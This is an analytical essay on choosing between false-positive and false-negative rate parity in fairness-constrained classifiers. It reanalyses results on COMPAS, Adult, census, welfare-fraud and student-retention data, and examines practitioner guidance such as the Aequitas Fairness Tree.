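Group-specific thresholds give clearer evidence that the choice of target matters. Switching the target moved the FPR gap by eight points and the FNR gap by seven, in the directions the theory predicts, and these differences are probably real. The change in accuracy from 0.659 to 0.653 could easily be noise, but the fall from the baseline's 0.668 to 0.645 under both constraints is less likely to be.

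Bechavod and Ligett tested on only 30% of the data, so each run is even noisier. They also define the gaps as absolute values and average them over five runs. Even with no true gap, test sets of that size would produce average absolute gaps of about 0.02 for the FPR and 0.03 for the FNR. Their best results, 0.01 to 0.04, are therefore about as close to zero as they could measure.

Another problem with comparing the two papers is that they chose their settings using different data. Bechavod and Ligett used only the training data, but they note that the results they copied from Zafar and colleagues came from settings chosen after looking at the test set. This favors settings that happened to do well on the test set, so those results, in the upper half of the table, are probably a little too good.

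The difference in splits has the opposite effect, because Bechavod and Ligett trained on 70% of the data instead of half. When they repeated the squared penalty with a 50-50 split, accuracy was 0.659 with gaps of 0.01 and 0.05. Adding group-specific thresholds brought both gaps to 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.655. That accuracy is still one percentage point higher than with thresholds alone, but the difference is only about one standard error.

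### Too many reoffenders in the file

In an independent study, Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year file. Records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could be followed for two full years. ProPublica's file correctly leaves out the people assessed after that date who did not reoffend, but it keeps the 998 who did. This raises the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

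The mistake hardly affects the COMPAS score's error rates. The correction leaves both FPRs unchanged because it removes nobody in the negative class from the data. The black FNR moves from 0.280 to 0.279 and the white FNR from 0.477 to 0.488, since the score flagged the extra reoffenders about as often as the others (62% and 63%). The PPVs change much more, falling from 0.63 to 0.55 for black defendants and from 0.59 to 0.49 for white defendants. The mistake therefore affected Northpointe's preferred measures more than ProPublica's.

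The extra reoffenders do affect a model trained on the file. Zafar and colleagues have the same numbers of black and white defendants as ProPublica's sample of 6,172, whose 45.5% reoffending rate shows that it includes the extra reoffenders. Their model therefore learned from data with too many positives, and its predicted risks are too high. If the extra reoffenders resemble the rest, a defendant with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of about 41%. Retraining on corrected data would probably flag fewer people, which would lower the FPRs and raise the FNRs. The gaps would probably keep their signs, but their sizes could differ from the reported 0.18 and −0.30.

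### Arrests are not crimes

Correcting the file would not fix the label. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that COMPAS and similar datasets are poorly suited to benchmarking. Police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime, and the chance of arrest varies with where and how they patrol, which is related to race. The two-year period also includes arrests after a defendant's case has closed, even though the score informs decisions about release before trial. Researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The records of race may also be wrong, and the COMPAS categories treat Hispanic as a race.

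Missed arrests can distort the measured FPR gap, especially if they are more common in one group. Suppose a tenth of the people recorded as not reoffending, in both groups, did reoffend without being caught, and that COMPAS flagged them as often as it flagged the reoffenders who were caught. Counting them as reoffenders lowers the FPR from 0.45 to 0.42 for black defendants and from 0.23 to 0.20 for white defendants, so the gap barely changes. If only white defendants had escaped arrest in this way, the true gap would be 0.25 instead of 0.21. If only black defendants had, it would be 0.18. To know whether the measured gap is too large or too small, a researcher would need to know how the chance of arrest differs between the groups.

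In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply the same criticism to the accuracy lost under fairness constraints. They argue that because rearrest data are biased, a constrained model that predicts rearrest less accurately is not necessarily worse at predicting crime. This is a fair objection to treating the fall from 0.668 to 0.645 as harm to public safety.

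They go further and say that fairness tools can make predictions of violent crime more accurate. That is much harder to establish because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that arrest rates for violent offenses also vary with race, so measuring violent rearrests instead would not remove the problem.

Bao and colleagues also object to assuming that fairer predictions lead to fairer outcomes. Judges decide how to use risk scores, and many ignore the recommendations. Some studies suggest that they do so more often for black defendants than for white ones. A classifier with equal error rates could therefore still lead to unequal detention. The results in the table do not measure how judges would use the predictions.

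### Later use of COMPAS

The constrained results from 2017 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) acknowledges the heavy criticism of COMPAS but still tests on it. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) runs all its fairness experiments on a version with 6,172 people, the same number as in ProPublica's sample, so it apparently keeps the extra reoffenders too. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers also often compare new methods with a small established set, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

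Newer results can be harder to use for choosing a target. *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) presents a method that adjusts a trained classifier without knowing each person's group at decision time. It changes the predictions that most reduce the gap relative to the classifier's confidence in them. The paper tests the method on COMPAS, but its measure of equalized odds, like Fairlearn's, keeps only the larger of the two gaps. By that measure, the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues would score 0.14 when it targets the FPR and 0.10 when it targets the FNR. Both scores are FNR gaps, so a reader could not tell from them how well either version of the constraint closed the FPR gap.

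*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) reports only one error rate by race for the COMPAS score, a "false negative rate" of nearly 44% for black defendants and 29% for everyone else. When reoffending is the positive class, black defendants have the lower FNR, so these figures make sense only if the positive class is people who do not reoffend. In the usual terms, they are FPRs. The gap of 14.5 points is smaller than ProPublica's 21, but the two gaps do not measure the same thing, because the paper compares black defendants with all others and first converts the scores into probabilities.

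## Adult and two other datasets: one gap is much larger than the other

On COMPAS both gaps are large, and closing either one narrows the other. On Adult, a set of US census records, the FNR gap is much larger than the FPR gap. When Bechavod and Ligett trained an ordinary classifier on it in 2017, the FNR gap between men and women was 0.39 and the FPR gap was 0.08.

### Men and women in Adult

Adult contains records of 48,842 people. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey and found more than 300 fairness papers that had used them. The task is to use facts such as education, occupation and marital status to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. High earners are the positive class, and researchers treat a positive label as good for the person, as it would be if a bank used it to grant loans. A false negative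 is a high earner whom the classifier labels as a low earner.

The groups are usually men and women. The base rate is 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, who make up a third of the records, according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026).

A classifier that minimizes errors labels people as high earners only if it estimates their chance of being one is above 50%. In Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so a woman needs much stronger evidence in the rest of her record to pass that threshold. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) reports that models trained on Adult predicted high earnings for about 25% to 26% of men and 5% to 7% of women.

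Those shares limit the error rates, regardless of which people receive the positive labels. Because 89.1% of the women are low earners, the women's FPR could not exceed 0.08 even if every positive label given to a woman were wrong. If every one were right, the models would still miss at least 36% of the high-earning women. For men, the same calculation allows an FPR as high as 0.37 and an FNR as low as 0.14. The women's FPR is therefore always close to zero, while their FNR can be much higher.

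*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* trained 101 random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, on resampled versions of the Adult data. The forests' predictions differed more often for men than for women, probably because so many women are far below the threshold.

### Bechavod and Ligett's results

Bechavod and Ligett used 30,162 of the records and ten features. Their software became unstable with large training sets, so they trained on 30% of the data and tested on the other 70%. They averaged the results of five runs. They did the same with two other datasets. One covers 20,839 law students, with race as the group and passing the bar exam as the positive class. The other covers 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, with sex as the group and default as the positive class.

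On COMPAS they had tried the penalties for the FPR and FNR gaps separately, but here they only tried both together. Each cell lists accuracy, absolute FPR gap and absolute FNR gap, in that order.

| Dataset | Baseline | Absolute penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.800, 0.08, 0.39 | 0.776, 0.00, 0.04 | 0.783, 0.00, 0.09 |
| Bar exam | 0.951, 0.16, 0.02 | 0.950, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.950, 0.00, 0.00 |
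| Credit cards | 0.807, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.807, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.806, 0.01, 0.02 |

Bechavod and Ligett conclude that the penalties nearly eliminated unfairness while accuracy stayed "quite high", though it suffered most on Adult. The absolute penalty's accuracy of 0.776 on Adult is less impressive than it looks, because most people in the dataset are not high earners. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) puts the share of high earners in the full Adult file at 23.9%, so a program that predicted "under $50,000" for everybody would be right 76.1% of the time. (The share may be slightly different in the 30,162 records.) The baseline beats that program by 3.9 points, and the absolute penalty lowers accuracy by 2.4 points from the baseline. With about 21,100 people in each test set, the standard error of accuracy is only about 0.3 points, so the loss is too large to be sampling noise.

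That program has no gap in either rate because it gives everyone the same label. A penalty can therefore close both gaps by moving the classifier towards predicting low earnings for everyone, which would be levelling down. Bechavod and Ligett report the gaps but not the rates themselves, so their table doesn't show whether the penalties made the classifier identify more of the high-earning women or miss more of the high-earning men.

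We can roughly reconstruct the baseline's rates from its accuracy, its gaps and the base rates if we assume that men have the higher FPR and women the higher FNR. A women's FPR of 0.02 would imply a men's FPR of 0.10 and FNRs of about 0.56 for men and 0.95 for women, which means the classifier would find about one in twenty high-earning women.

### The FPR gap on its own

If an engineer equalized only the FPRs on Adult with a tolerance of 0.10, the baseline would pass, and the constraint would do nothing about the 39-point FNR gap. With a tolerance of 0.05, the engineer would have to remove only three points from the FPR gap and might well think the problem was nearly solved. Closing the FPR gap should also narrow the FNR gap, since the two have opposite signs, but Bechavod and Ligett did not test by how much.

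Xue and colleagues chose the FPR gap between men and women as a target on Adult, with tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05. Ordinary training often exceeded these tolerances on new data, much as it had with demographic parity. A slack constraint would rarely be violated this way, so the FPR constraint was probably binding.

A better baseline makes Adult look less lopsided. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* reports errors by sex for a logistic regression. Its tables need a correction first, because the figures labeled FPR and FNR add up to the total error. They are shares of the whole group, not of the negative or positive class. Dividing them by the size of each class gives the usual rates:

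| | Men | Women | Gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of the group | 7.0% | 2.3% | |
| False negatives, share of the group | 12.2% | 5.5% | |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| FNR | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The FPR gap is about the same as in Bechavod and Ligett's experiment, but the FNR gap is only a quarter as large. Two differences between the models may explain this. Bechavod and Ligett gave their classifier each person's sex as a feature, and the other model did not use it. Their baseline was also weak, with an accuracy of 80.0%, while Ding and colleagues got 85% from a standard logistic regression and *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* got 87.5% from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. A model that learns little about individuals gives most of them scores near their group's base rate, which for women on Adult is far below the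 threshold. The gap of 0.39 therefore describes one weak classifier from 2017 rather than the dataset itself.

A low-earning man is about four times as likely as a low-earning woman to wrongly get a positive label. The seven-point difference in FPR understates this disparity, for the reasons given earlier about rates near zero. Since a positive label is the good one here, both errors favor men, because the classifier misses a larger share of high-earning women and wrongly gives a positive label to a larger share of low-earning men.

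### The bar exam and the credit cards

The bar-exam data reverse the pattern, with an FPR gap of 0.16 between racial groups and an FNR gap of 0.02. Unlike in Adult, most cases are positive. Most students pass, so the classifier predicts a pass for nearly everyone and misses few of those who do pass. If it predicts failure for 3% of students and 95% pass, the overall FNR cannot be above about 0.03. Few students fail, and the share of them the classifier wrongly predicts will pass can differ a lot between groups.

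"Equal opportunity" constrains the FNR gap, which is the larger gap on Adult. An engineer who applied it to the bar exam data would also constrain the FNR gap, since passing is the desirable outcome. The baseline already meets a tolerance of 0.05 on that gap, so the 16-point FPR gap would remain.

Closing both gaps on the bar-exam data lowered accuracy only from 0.951 to 0.950. But if about 95% of the students pass, as the accuracies suggest, a program that predicted a pass for everyone would also score about 0.95 and have no gap in either rate. Bechavod and Ligett don't report that comparison, and without it the result is weak evidence that fairness requires little loss of accuracy. A test set of about 14,600 students would contain only about 730 failures, so the FPR gap is much less precise than the FNR gap.

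On the credit-card data, both gaps are small from the start, at 0.01 for FPR and 0.05 for FNR. With a tolerance of 0.05, both constraints are slack or very nearly so, and the penalties changed accuracy by at most 0.001, so these data are little help in choosing between the targets. The positive class is also a bad outcome here, default. A false negative is a defaulter whom the bank takes for a safe customer, and a false positive is someone who might be wrongly refused credit. An engineer who wants to protect deserving borrowers would therefore look at the FPR gap, which is already only 0.01.

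### Replacing Adult

Ding and colleagues argue that researchers should stop relying on Adult. Their main objection is to its $50,000 income threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Most Black people and women in the data are therefore negatives, and a classifier can be right about them by predicting low earnings. A standard logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, compared with 85% overall. Someone who checked only accuracy would think this model favored women and Black people, although models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

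To test how much the income threshold matters, they rebuilt the dataset from census sources with the actual incomes included. The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, and matches 13 of its 15 variables exactly. They then raised the threshold in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and retrained at each step. Both the FNR gap and the accuracy lost by applying fairness methods changed substantially. Closing the gap reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high thresholds, there were so few positives that the intervals around the FNR gap became too wide to compare methods.

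This experiment did not measure the FPR gap, but it would probably change as well. With the income threshold near the median, about half the people are positives, the classifier makes far more positive predictions, and the women's FPR is no longer close to zero. A gap that looks negligible on Adult may look that way because of the threshold the dataset's creators chose.

To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey. The figures below are for the whole United States in 2018. The constant predictor predicts the more common label for everyone.

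| Task | What it predicts | Records | Constant predictor | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income over $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
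| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold, but by 2018 about 37% of the people in the dataset earned more than that. With gradient boosting, the FNR was 42.0% for white people and 53.5% for Black people on the 1994 data, and 33.5% and 48.3% on the 2018 data. The signed gap (white minus Black) widened from −0.115 to −0.148, even though the newer dataset is over 30 times as large and the classifier missed a smaller share of high earners in both groups.

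Results also vary by state. Using group-specific thresholds to enforce demographic parity on ACSIncome reduced accuracy by less than one point in some states and by close to five in others. A model that met the constraint in its training state could violate it in another. An engineer should therefore measure the gaps in the population where the classifier will be used.

### Thresholds after training

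The new datasets allowed a much larger comparison of fairness methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) asked whether the hundreds of methods published since 2016 improve on a simple method from that year, which sets a separate threshold for each group.

They compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including algorithms with no fairness method, on the five census tasks and a survey of medical visits. The target was equalized odds. They trained each combination 50 times with different settings, which makes 1,000 models per comparison. They ran every census task twice, once with four racial groups and once with only white and Black people, and the medical survey once, for 11,000 models in total.

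Cruz and Hardt found the model with the most accurate scores on validation data, ignoring fairness, then computed its best group-specific thresholds at every tolerance, in steps of 0.01. They compared the results with all 1,000 models on separate test data. In all 11 comparisons, the model with these thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of unfairness, within the margin of error.

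Earlier papers had often found thresholds to be inferior, and Cruz and Hardt blame two errors in how those papers made the comparison:

- Unequal tolerances. Researchers usually applied thresholds to reach exact equality, while the rival methods left some gap open. A looser tolerance allows higher accuracy, so the thresholds looked worse than they were. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any tolerance.
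- Unequal base models. If a fairness method built on gradient boosting beats thresholds applied to a logistic regression, the boosting may deserve the credit. To separate the two, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained for fairness and choose new group thresholds that maximize its accuracy. They call this "unprocessing". It reveals how accurate the model's scores are without the constraint, and models can then compete on equal terms.

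Both problems affect the 2017 COMPAS results, in which Bechavod and Ligett's squared penalty was more accurate than group-specific thresholds. The two methods left different gaps and started from different baselines. Cruz and Hardt can't settle the comparison because they excluded COMPAS over its data problems.

Training for fairness sometimes helped in their experiments. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed, possibly because some of these methods use far more computation, at least ten times as much in the slowest cases. Even on those tasks, thresholds on that model's scores gave the best results at each tolerance.

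Hardt helped invent the winning method, but the code and the results for every model are public. The study's scope is a more serious limitation. All the data are tables of facts about people, and on such data gradient boosting probably comes close to the best possible predictions. Theorists have also constructed cases in which thresholds do badly. Finally, the method requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which the law may not allow.

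Where those conditions hold, the engineer can wait until after training to choose between the FNR and the FPR, because the same scores can be used for every target and finding the thresholds usually takes a few seconds. Before deciding, the engineer can compute how an FNR limit, an FPR limit, or both together would change each gap and the accuracy.

### Separate gaps on newer data

Like Fairlearn, Cruz and Hardt report only the larger of the two gaps. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model's larger gap was 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with only white and Black people. The 0.16 is close to the FNR gap of 0.148 that Ding and colleagues measured on the same task, which suggests the FNR gap is the larger one there too.

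The measure is more useful when it is tiny, because then both gaps must be tiny too. With only white and Black people in the data, it was below 0.01 on ACSMobility and ACSEmployment before any fairness method was applied, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using the two-group versions of these tasks to compare fairness methods. The gaps were probably small for different reasons. On ACSMobility, even the best model was only a few points more accurate than the constant predictor, which has no gaps. On ACSEmployment, the model was right 83% of the time, so it did predict about equally well for both groups.

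*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* gives both kinds of error by group for several newer datasets, and finds that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone intervenes. But the shares in its tables can hide a large gap. Its logistic regression for New York mortgage applications in 2017 shows why. The positive class appears to be approved applications, and false positives make up 11.3% of nonwhite applicants and 11.5% of white ones, a difference of 0.2 points. A group's base rate equals the share of positive labels, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives, so the usual rates can be recovered:

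| | Nonwhite | White | Gap (nonwhite − white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels, share of the group | 73.3% | 84.8% | |
| False positives, share of the group | 11.3% | 11.5% | |
| False negatives, share of the group | 8.4% | 5.4% | |
| Base rate | 70.4% | 78.7% | |
| FPR | 0.38 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| FNR | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The FPR gap is 16 points, about three times the FNR gap. Positives are common, as in the bar exam data, where the FPR gap is also the larger one. The same correction supports the paper's conclusion for employment in California, where its random forests have an FPR of 0.23 for both nonwhite and white people, and FNRs of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively.

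Recent papers still use Adult. In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) constrain the FNR on Adult and equalized odds on the Taiwanese credit data. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) tests a new method on Adult with sex as the group, and measures the TPR gap and demographic parity. The TPR gap is a sensible target there because the classifier misses so many high-earning women. But without the FPR gap, a reader cannot tell whether the method also brought men's and women's false-positive rates closer together or reversed which is higher.

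## How practitioners decide which error rate to equalize

Most practical guides start with who is hurt by a wrong decision, rather than with which gap is larger. The FNR gap is larger on the Adult dataset, and the FPR gap is larger on the bar-exam data. An engineer can use this comparison to see which constraint would change the classifier, but not to decide which gap is worth closing.

### Punitive and assistive decisions

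*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source toolkit for auditing classifiers. Data scientists and policymakers who tried the toolkit before its release complained that it had too many measures and no guidance on which one fitted their problem. The team then worked with policymakers on a decision diagram, the Fairness Tree, which sorts classifiers by what happens to the people they select.

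If selection could hurt people, as a fine or a denial of bail does, the organization should compare false positives across groups. If selection helps people, as housing assistance does, it should compare false negatives, because the people it harms are those who needed help and did not get it. The user then has to decide among whom the chance of an error should be equal:

| Whose chances should be equal? | Punitive decision | Assistive decision |
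|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | False positives ÷ group size | False negatives ÷ group size |
| People who were selected (punitive) or left out (assistive) | False discovery rate | False omission rate |
| People who should not be selected (punitive) or who need help (assistive) | FPR | FNR |

The false omission rate is the share of negative labels that are wrong.

The rule applies when a positive label triggers the intervention. The hypothetical lender would therefore equalize the FNR if its classifier detects repayers and the FPR if it detects defaulters. Either choice protects the same people, applicants who would repay but are denied loans.

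Saleiro and colleagues also recommend comparing false positives when an intervention is very expensive. This is a different kind of reason, because the organization bears the expense rather than the person it selects. Their advice therefore conflicts for a costly programme that helps people, since the help it provides is a reason to compare false negatives instead.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) reprints the tree for the city's own developers. Its assistive example is a model that distributes a scarce subsidy, and its punitive example is one that predicts fraud. When an organization can help only a small fraction of the people in need, the tree recommends comparing recall. For models that are both punitive and assistive, the handbook recommends equalized odds. (Its formula for equalized odds is wrong, however. It divides true positives by all positive labels, which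 gives the PPV, so a developer who copied it would equalize how reliable the labels are and might leave both error rates unequal.)

According to the handbook, the false discovery rate is also a practical choice because a city can calculate it from the people it has investigated, whereas it rarely learns about fraud that its model missed. Practitioners may therefore choose a measure based on the data they have, even when another measure would better reflect the harm.

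### Different answers in criminal justice

Criminal justice includes both kinds of decision, so the error rate to equalize under the rule varies within the field. The tree illustrates the FPR with people who are denied bail when they should get it, and the handbook recommends comparing false positives in a model that predicts reoffending. But when Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that predicted reoffending in a large US city, they looked at false negatives, because the city planned to offer extra support to the people it selected. For another model, which predicted which police officers would have a harmful encounter with the public, they looked at both kinds of error. The department would respond with training or counseling, which may help an officer, but an officer the model missed could hurt someone else.

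Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, choose the FNR. They propose minimizing a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' FNRs within a tolerance of each other, such as five percentage points. They reason that exact equality may be impossible and that a tolerance allows higher accuracy.

Wu and colleagues make a weak case for equalizing the FNR. They call equal FNRs a canonical setup, similar to equal opportunity, but Hardt and colleagues chose that target for settings where the positive class is the desirable outcome, and in criminal justice it usually isn't. Wu and colleagues also point out that failing to prosecute a suspect can endanger a community, while prosecuting too many people wastes resources and creates stigma. A better argument would be that, if people mostly commit crimes against members of their own group,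 a classifier that misses more of one group's offenders gives potential victims in that group less protection. A wrongly detained defendant would still have reason to care more about the FPR.

The proposal also needs correcting before anyone could use it. The printed definition of the FNR counts positive labels among people outside the positive class, which is the FPR. The final version of the objective adds up only false negatives, so a classifier that labeled everyone dangerous would have an FNR of zero in every group and would be an optimal solution. An earlier formula in the paper includes a penalty for false positives, and an engineer would have to restore that term.

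Wu and colleagues raise another objection to their own tolerance. When the constraint binds, the gap ends up at the limit, and someone has to decide which group has the higher error rate. In their example of credit applications, a five-point tolerance could leave black applicants five points more likely than white applicants to be wrongly refused, but a five-point gap in the other direction could bring a legal challenge.

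On COMPAS, constraining either error rate narrowed both gaps. The choice of which rate to equalize therefore matters much less there than where only one gap is large or both gaps have the same sign.

### Google's policy classifier

Beutel and colleagues gave two reasons for targeting the FPR in a classifier they studied at Google. A false positive hurts a user who did nothing wrong, and the two sensitive groups generally had lower FNRs than other users. Those groups' FPRs were 5.3 and 2.18 times those of other users.

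A lower FNR disadvantages a group here because the system catches a larger share of the group's violations, while violators outside the group more often escape. Both gaps therefore work against the sensitive groups. An engineer who constrained the FNR because it is Hardt's "equal opportunity" rate would have protected rule-breakers from unequal enforcement.

The team first replaced its linear model with a small neural network, which cut the FPR ratio for the first group from 2.62 to 1.44. These figures are lower than 5.3, apparently because they compare items with similar human ratings. A penalty on the correlation between predictions and group membership then reduced the ratio to 1.05. An adversarial method, in which a second part of the network is trained to predict the group from the model's internal features, did about as well but was harder to train reliably.

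The second group gained less. The neural network reduced the group's ratio from 1.76 to 1.25 but raised the FPR both for the group and for everyone else. With penalties for both groups at once, the team reached a ratio of 1.11 for the second group, but the group's FPR did not fall, so its users were no less likely to be wrongly penalized. Beutel and colleagues call for future work on accuracy for this reason. They did not report how the FNRs changed, which would have been hard to measure with so few known violations.

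### Face recognition

Face recognition is another case where the more worrying error has the larger gap. NIST found that false positives differ between demographic groups much more than false negatives do. How much each error matters depends on how people use the algorithm.

To unlock, a phone compares a face with one stored identity. NIST points out that a false negative may be only an inconvenience, because the owner can usually try again. A false positive would let a stranger in. When investigators search a database for a face, a false positive puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. An algorithm with equal FNRs could therefore still expose one group to suspicion much more often than others. NIST's summary of demographic effects lists both error rates by age, sex and race, so a buyer can look up whichever one matters for the planned use.

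### A programme with 150 places

The Los Angeles City Attorney's office wanted to help people who repeatedly return to the criminal justice system. Its staff would prepare a plan for each selected person, such as diversion to social services, and use it if that person came back with a new case. In *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) reasoned that a false positive would waste staff time but hurt nobody, so they focused on false negatives, the people the model missed.

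With only 150 places, every group's FNR was close to 100%, so the team compared recall instead. The highest recall in any group was 0.81%, and for white people it was 0.66%. These differences matter because recall measures how the places are divided among the people who need them. Hispanic people received a far smaller share of places than their share of returns.

The office could equalize recall in two ways. It could add places for the underserved groups, which meant preparing 218 plans, or it could keep 150 places and redistribute them. Redistribution lowered precision (PPV) from 72.7% to 70.7%, so the 150 places went to three fewer people who actually returned.

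Rodolfa and colleagues also offered a version that deliberately gave groups with higher rates of return proportionally higher recall (1.04% for black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for white people). If the programme works equally well for everyone, equal recall would reduce returns by the same proportion in each group and leave the existing disparities in place. The unequal version could shrink those disparities over time. The choice depended on the office's goals, and the researchers left it to the office.

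The reoffending model in the Aequitas audit was almost certainly from the same project. It had the same 150 places, precision of 73% and overall return rate of 4.4%, and two of the Aequitas authors worked on both. Saleiro and colleagues also rejected the FNR, but replaced it with the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for black people and 3.5% for white people. They reported this as a disparity of 1.6.

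The later paper was right to abandon that measure. The model selected 150 of 415,614 people, so the share who returned among those it left out (4.40%) was almost the same as the share among everyone (4.42%). The disparity of 1.6 is just the ratio of the two groups' base rates. The audit's figures imply that the data included about 90,000 black people, so even if the office had given all 150 places to black people who would return, the group's false omission rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

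Recall is also unstable in a programme this small. White people filled about 15 of the 150 places in the audit, so a few different outcomes would have changed their recall considerably.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam built a model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate, with applications that deserved investigation as the positive class. An investigator can demand bank statements and visit an applicant's home, so the city treated the model as punitive. It chose to equalize false positives as a share of each whole group, which is the first option in the Fairness Tree's punitive column.

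Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model by nationality. The FNRs in the last row can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% | 18.5 | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% | 4.0 | 1.29 |
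| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | −6.3 | 0.84 |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% | 18.0 | 1.70 |
| FNR | 40.8% | 55.6% | −14.8 | 0.73 |

The city's chosen measure differed by four percentage points between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the FPRs differed by 18. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model would already have met a constraint on the city's measure, even though non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were flagged 1.7 times as often as their Dutch counterparts.

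The two measures differ because the share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals its FPR multiplied by the share of the group that did not deserve investigation. About 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants did not deserve investigation, so equalizing the wrongly flagged shares would still have left the non-Dutch FPR about 1.3 times the Dutch one. The city's measure therefore allowed a higher FPR in the group with a higher share of positives. This is a concern when the labels may be biased, and the city admitted that its staff's labels involved subjective interpretation.

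The city reweighted the training examples to correct the model. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that didn't deserve investigation. On the test data, the share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal in the two groups. But the correction widened the gap in false discovery rates, as well as the FPR gap between parents, who already had the higher rate, and other applicants.

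In mid-2023 the city piloted the corrected model on real applications. The model now wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants than of non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It was also barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it that November. Equalizing a different error rate would probably not have saved the project, since the gaps changed direction between the test data and the pilot. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the decision threshold was too low for real applications, which would explain the many false positives but not why the bias reversed.

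*Researchworthiness*, a public entry on the tool in the Algorithm Register, now lists the tool as out of use. The entry still includes the city's assessment that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### Early warnings at an Ontario college

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts which new students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college buys its system from a vendor and cannot change the model, so the researchers built their own replica and tested six methods that adjust predictions after the model makes them.

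The positive class is students who finish. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the advisers never hear about, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time and may feel stigmatized. The programme is assistive, but someone who applied "assistive means FNR" without checking the positive class would constrain the less serious error. The baseline rates on 42,138 test records show how much this matters:

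| Group | FPR (struggling students missed) | FNR (successful students flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.561 | 0.034 |
| Men | 0.406 | 0.069 |
| International students | 0.563 | 0.019 |
| Domestic students | 0.438 | 0.079 |
| Under 25 | 0.430 | 0.062 |
| 25 to 35 | 0.621 | 0.021 |
| Over 35 | 0.668 | 0.034 |

The FPRs differ by 12 to 24 points, while no FNR gap is larger than six points. The FNR gap between women and men would already satisfy an equal-opportunity constraint with a tolerance of 0.05.

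One of the six methods, an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' bias-score method, nevertheless changed 4,842 predictions to meet that constraint for gender. The likely reason is a third group of only 42 students in the test data, whose gender was unknown. Eighteen of them finished their programmes, and the model had correctly predicted this for 12. To bring this group's TPR level with the others, the method predicted success for almost everyone. The FPR rose from 0.561 to 0.837 for women and from 0.406 to 0.734 for men.

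These rates imply that about 3,400 of the changed predictions removed struggling students from the advisers' list. The list then covered about 22% of struggling students, down from about 53%. An auditor who looked only at gaps would have approved the changes, because the FNR gap between women and men had almost vanished and the FPR gap had narrowed from 0.155 to 0.103.

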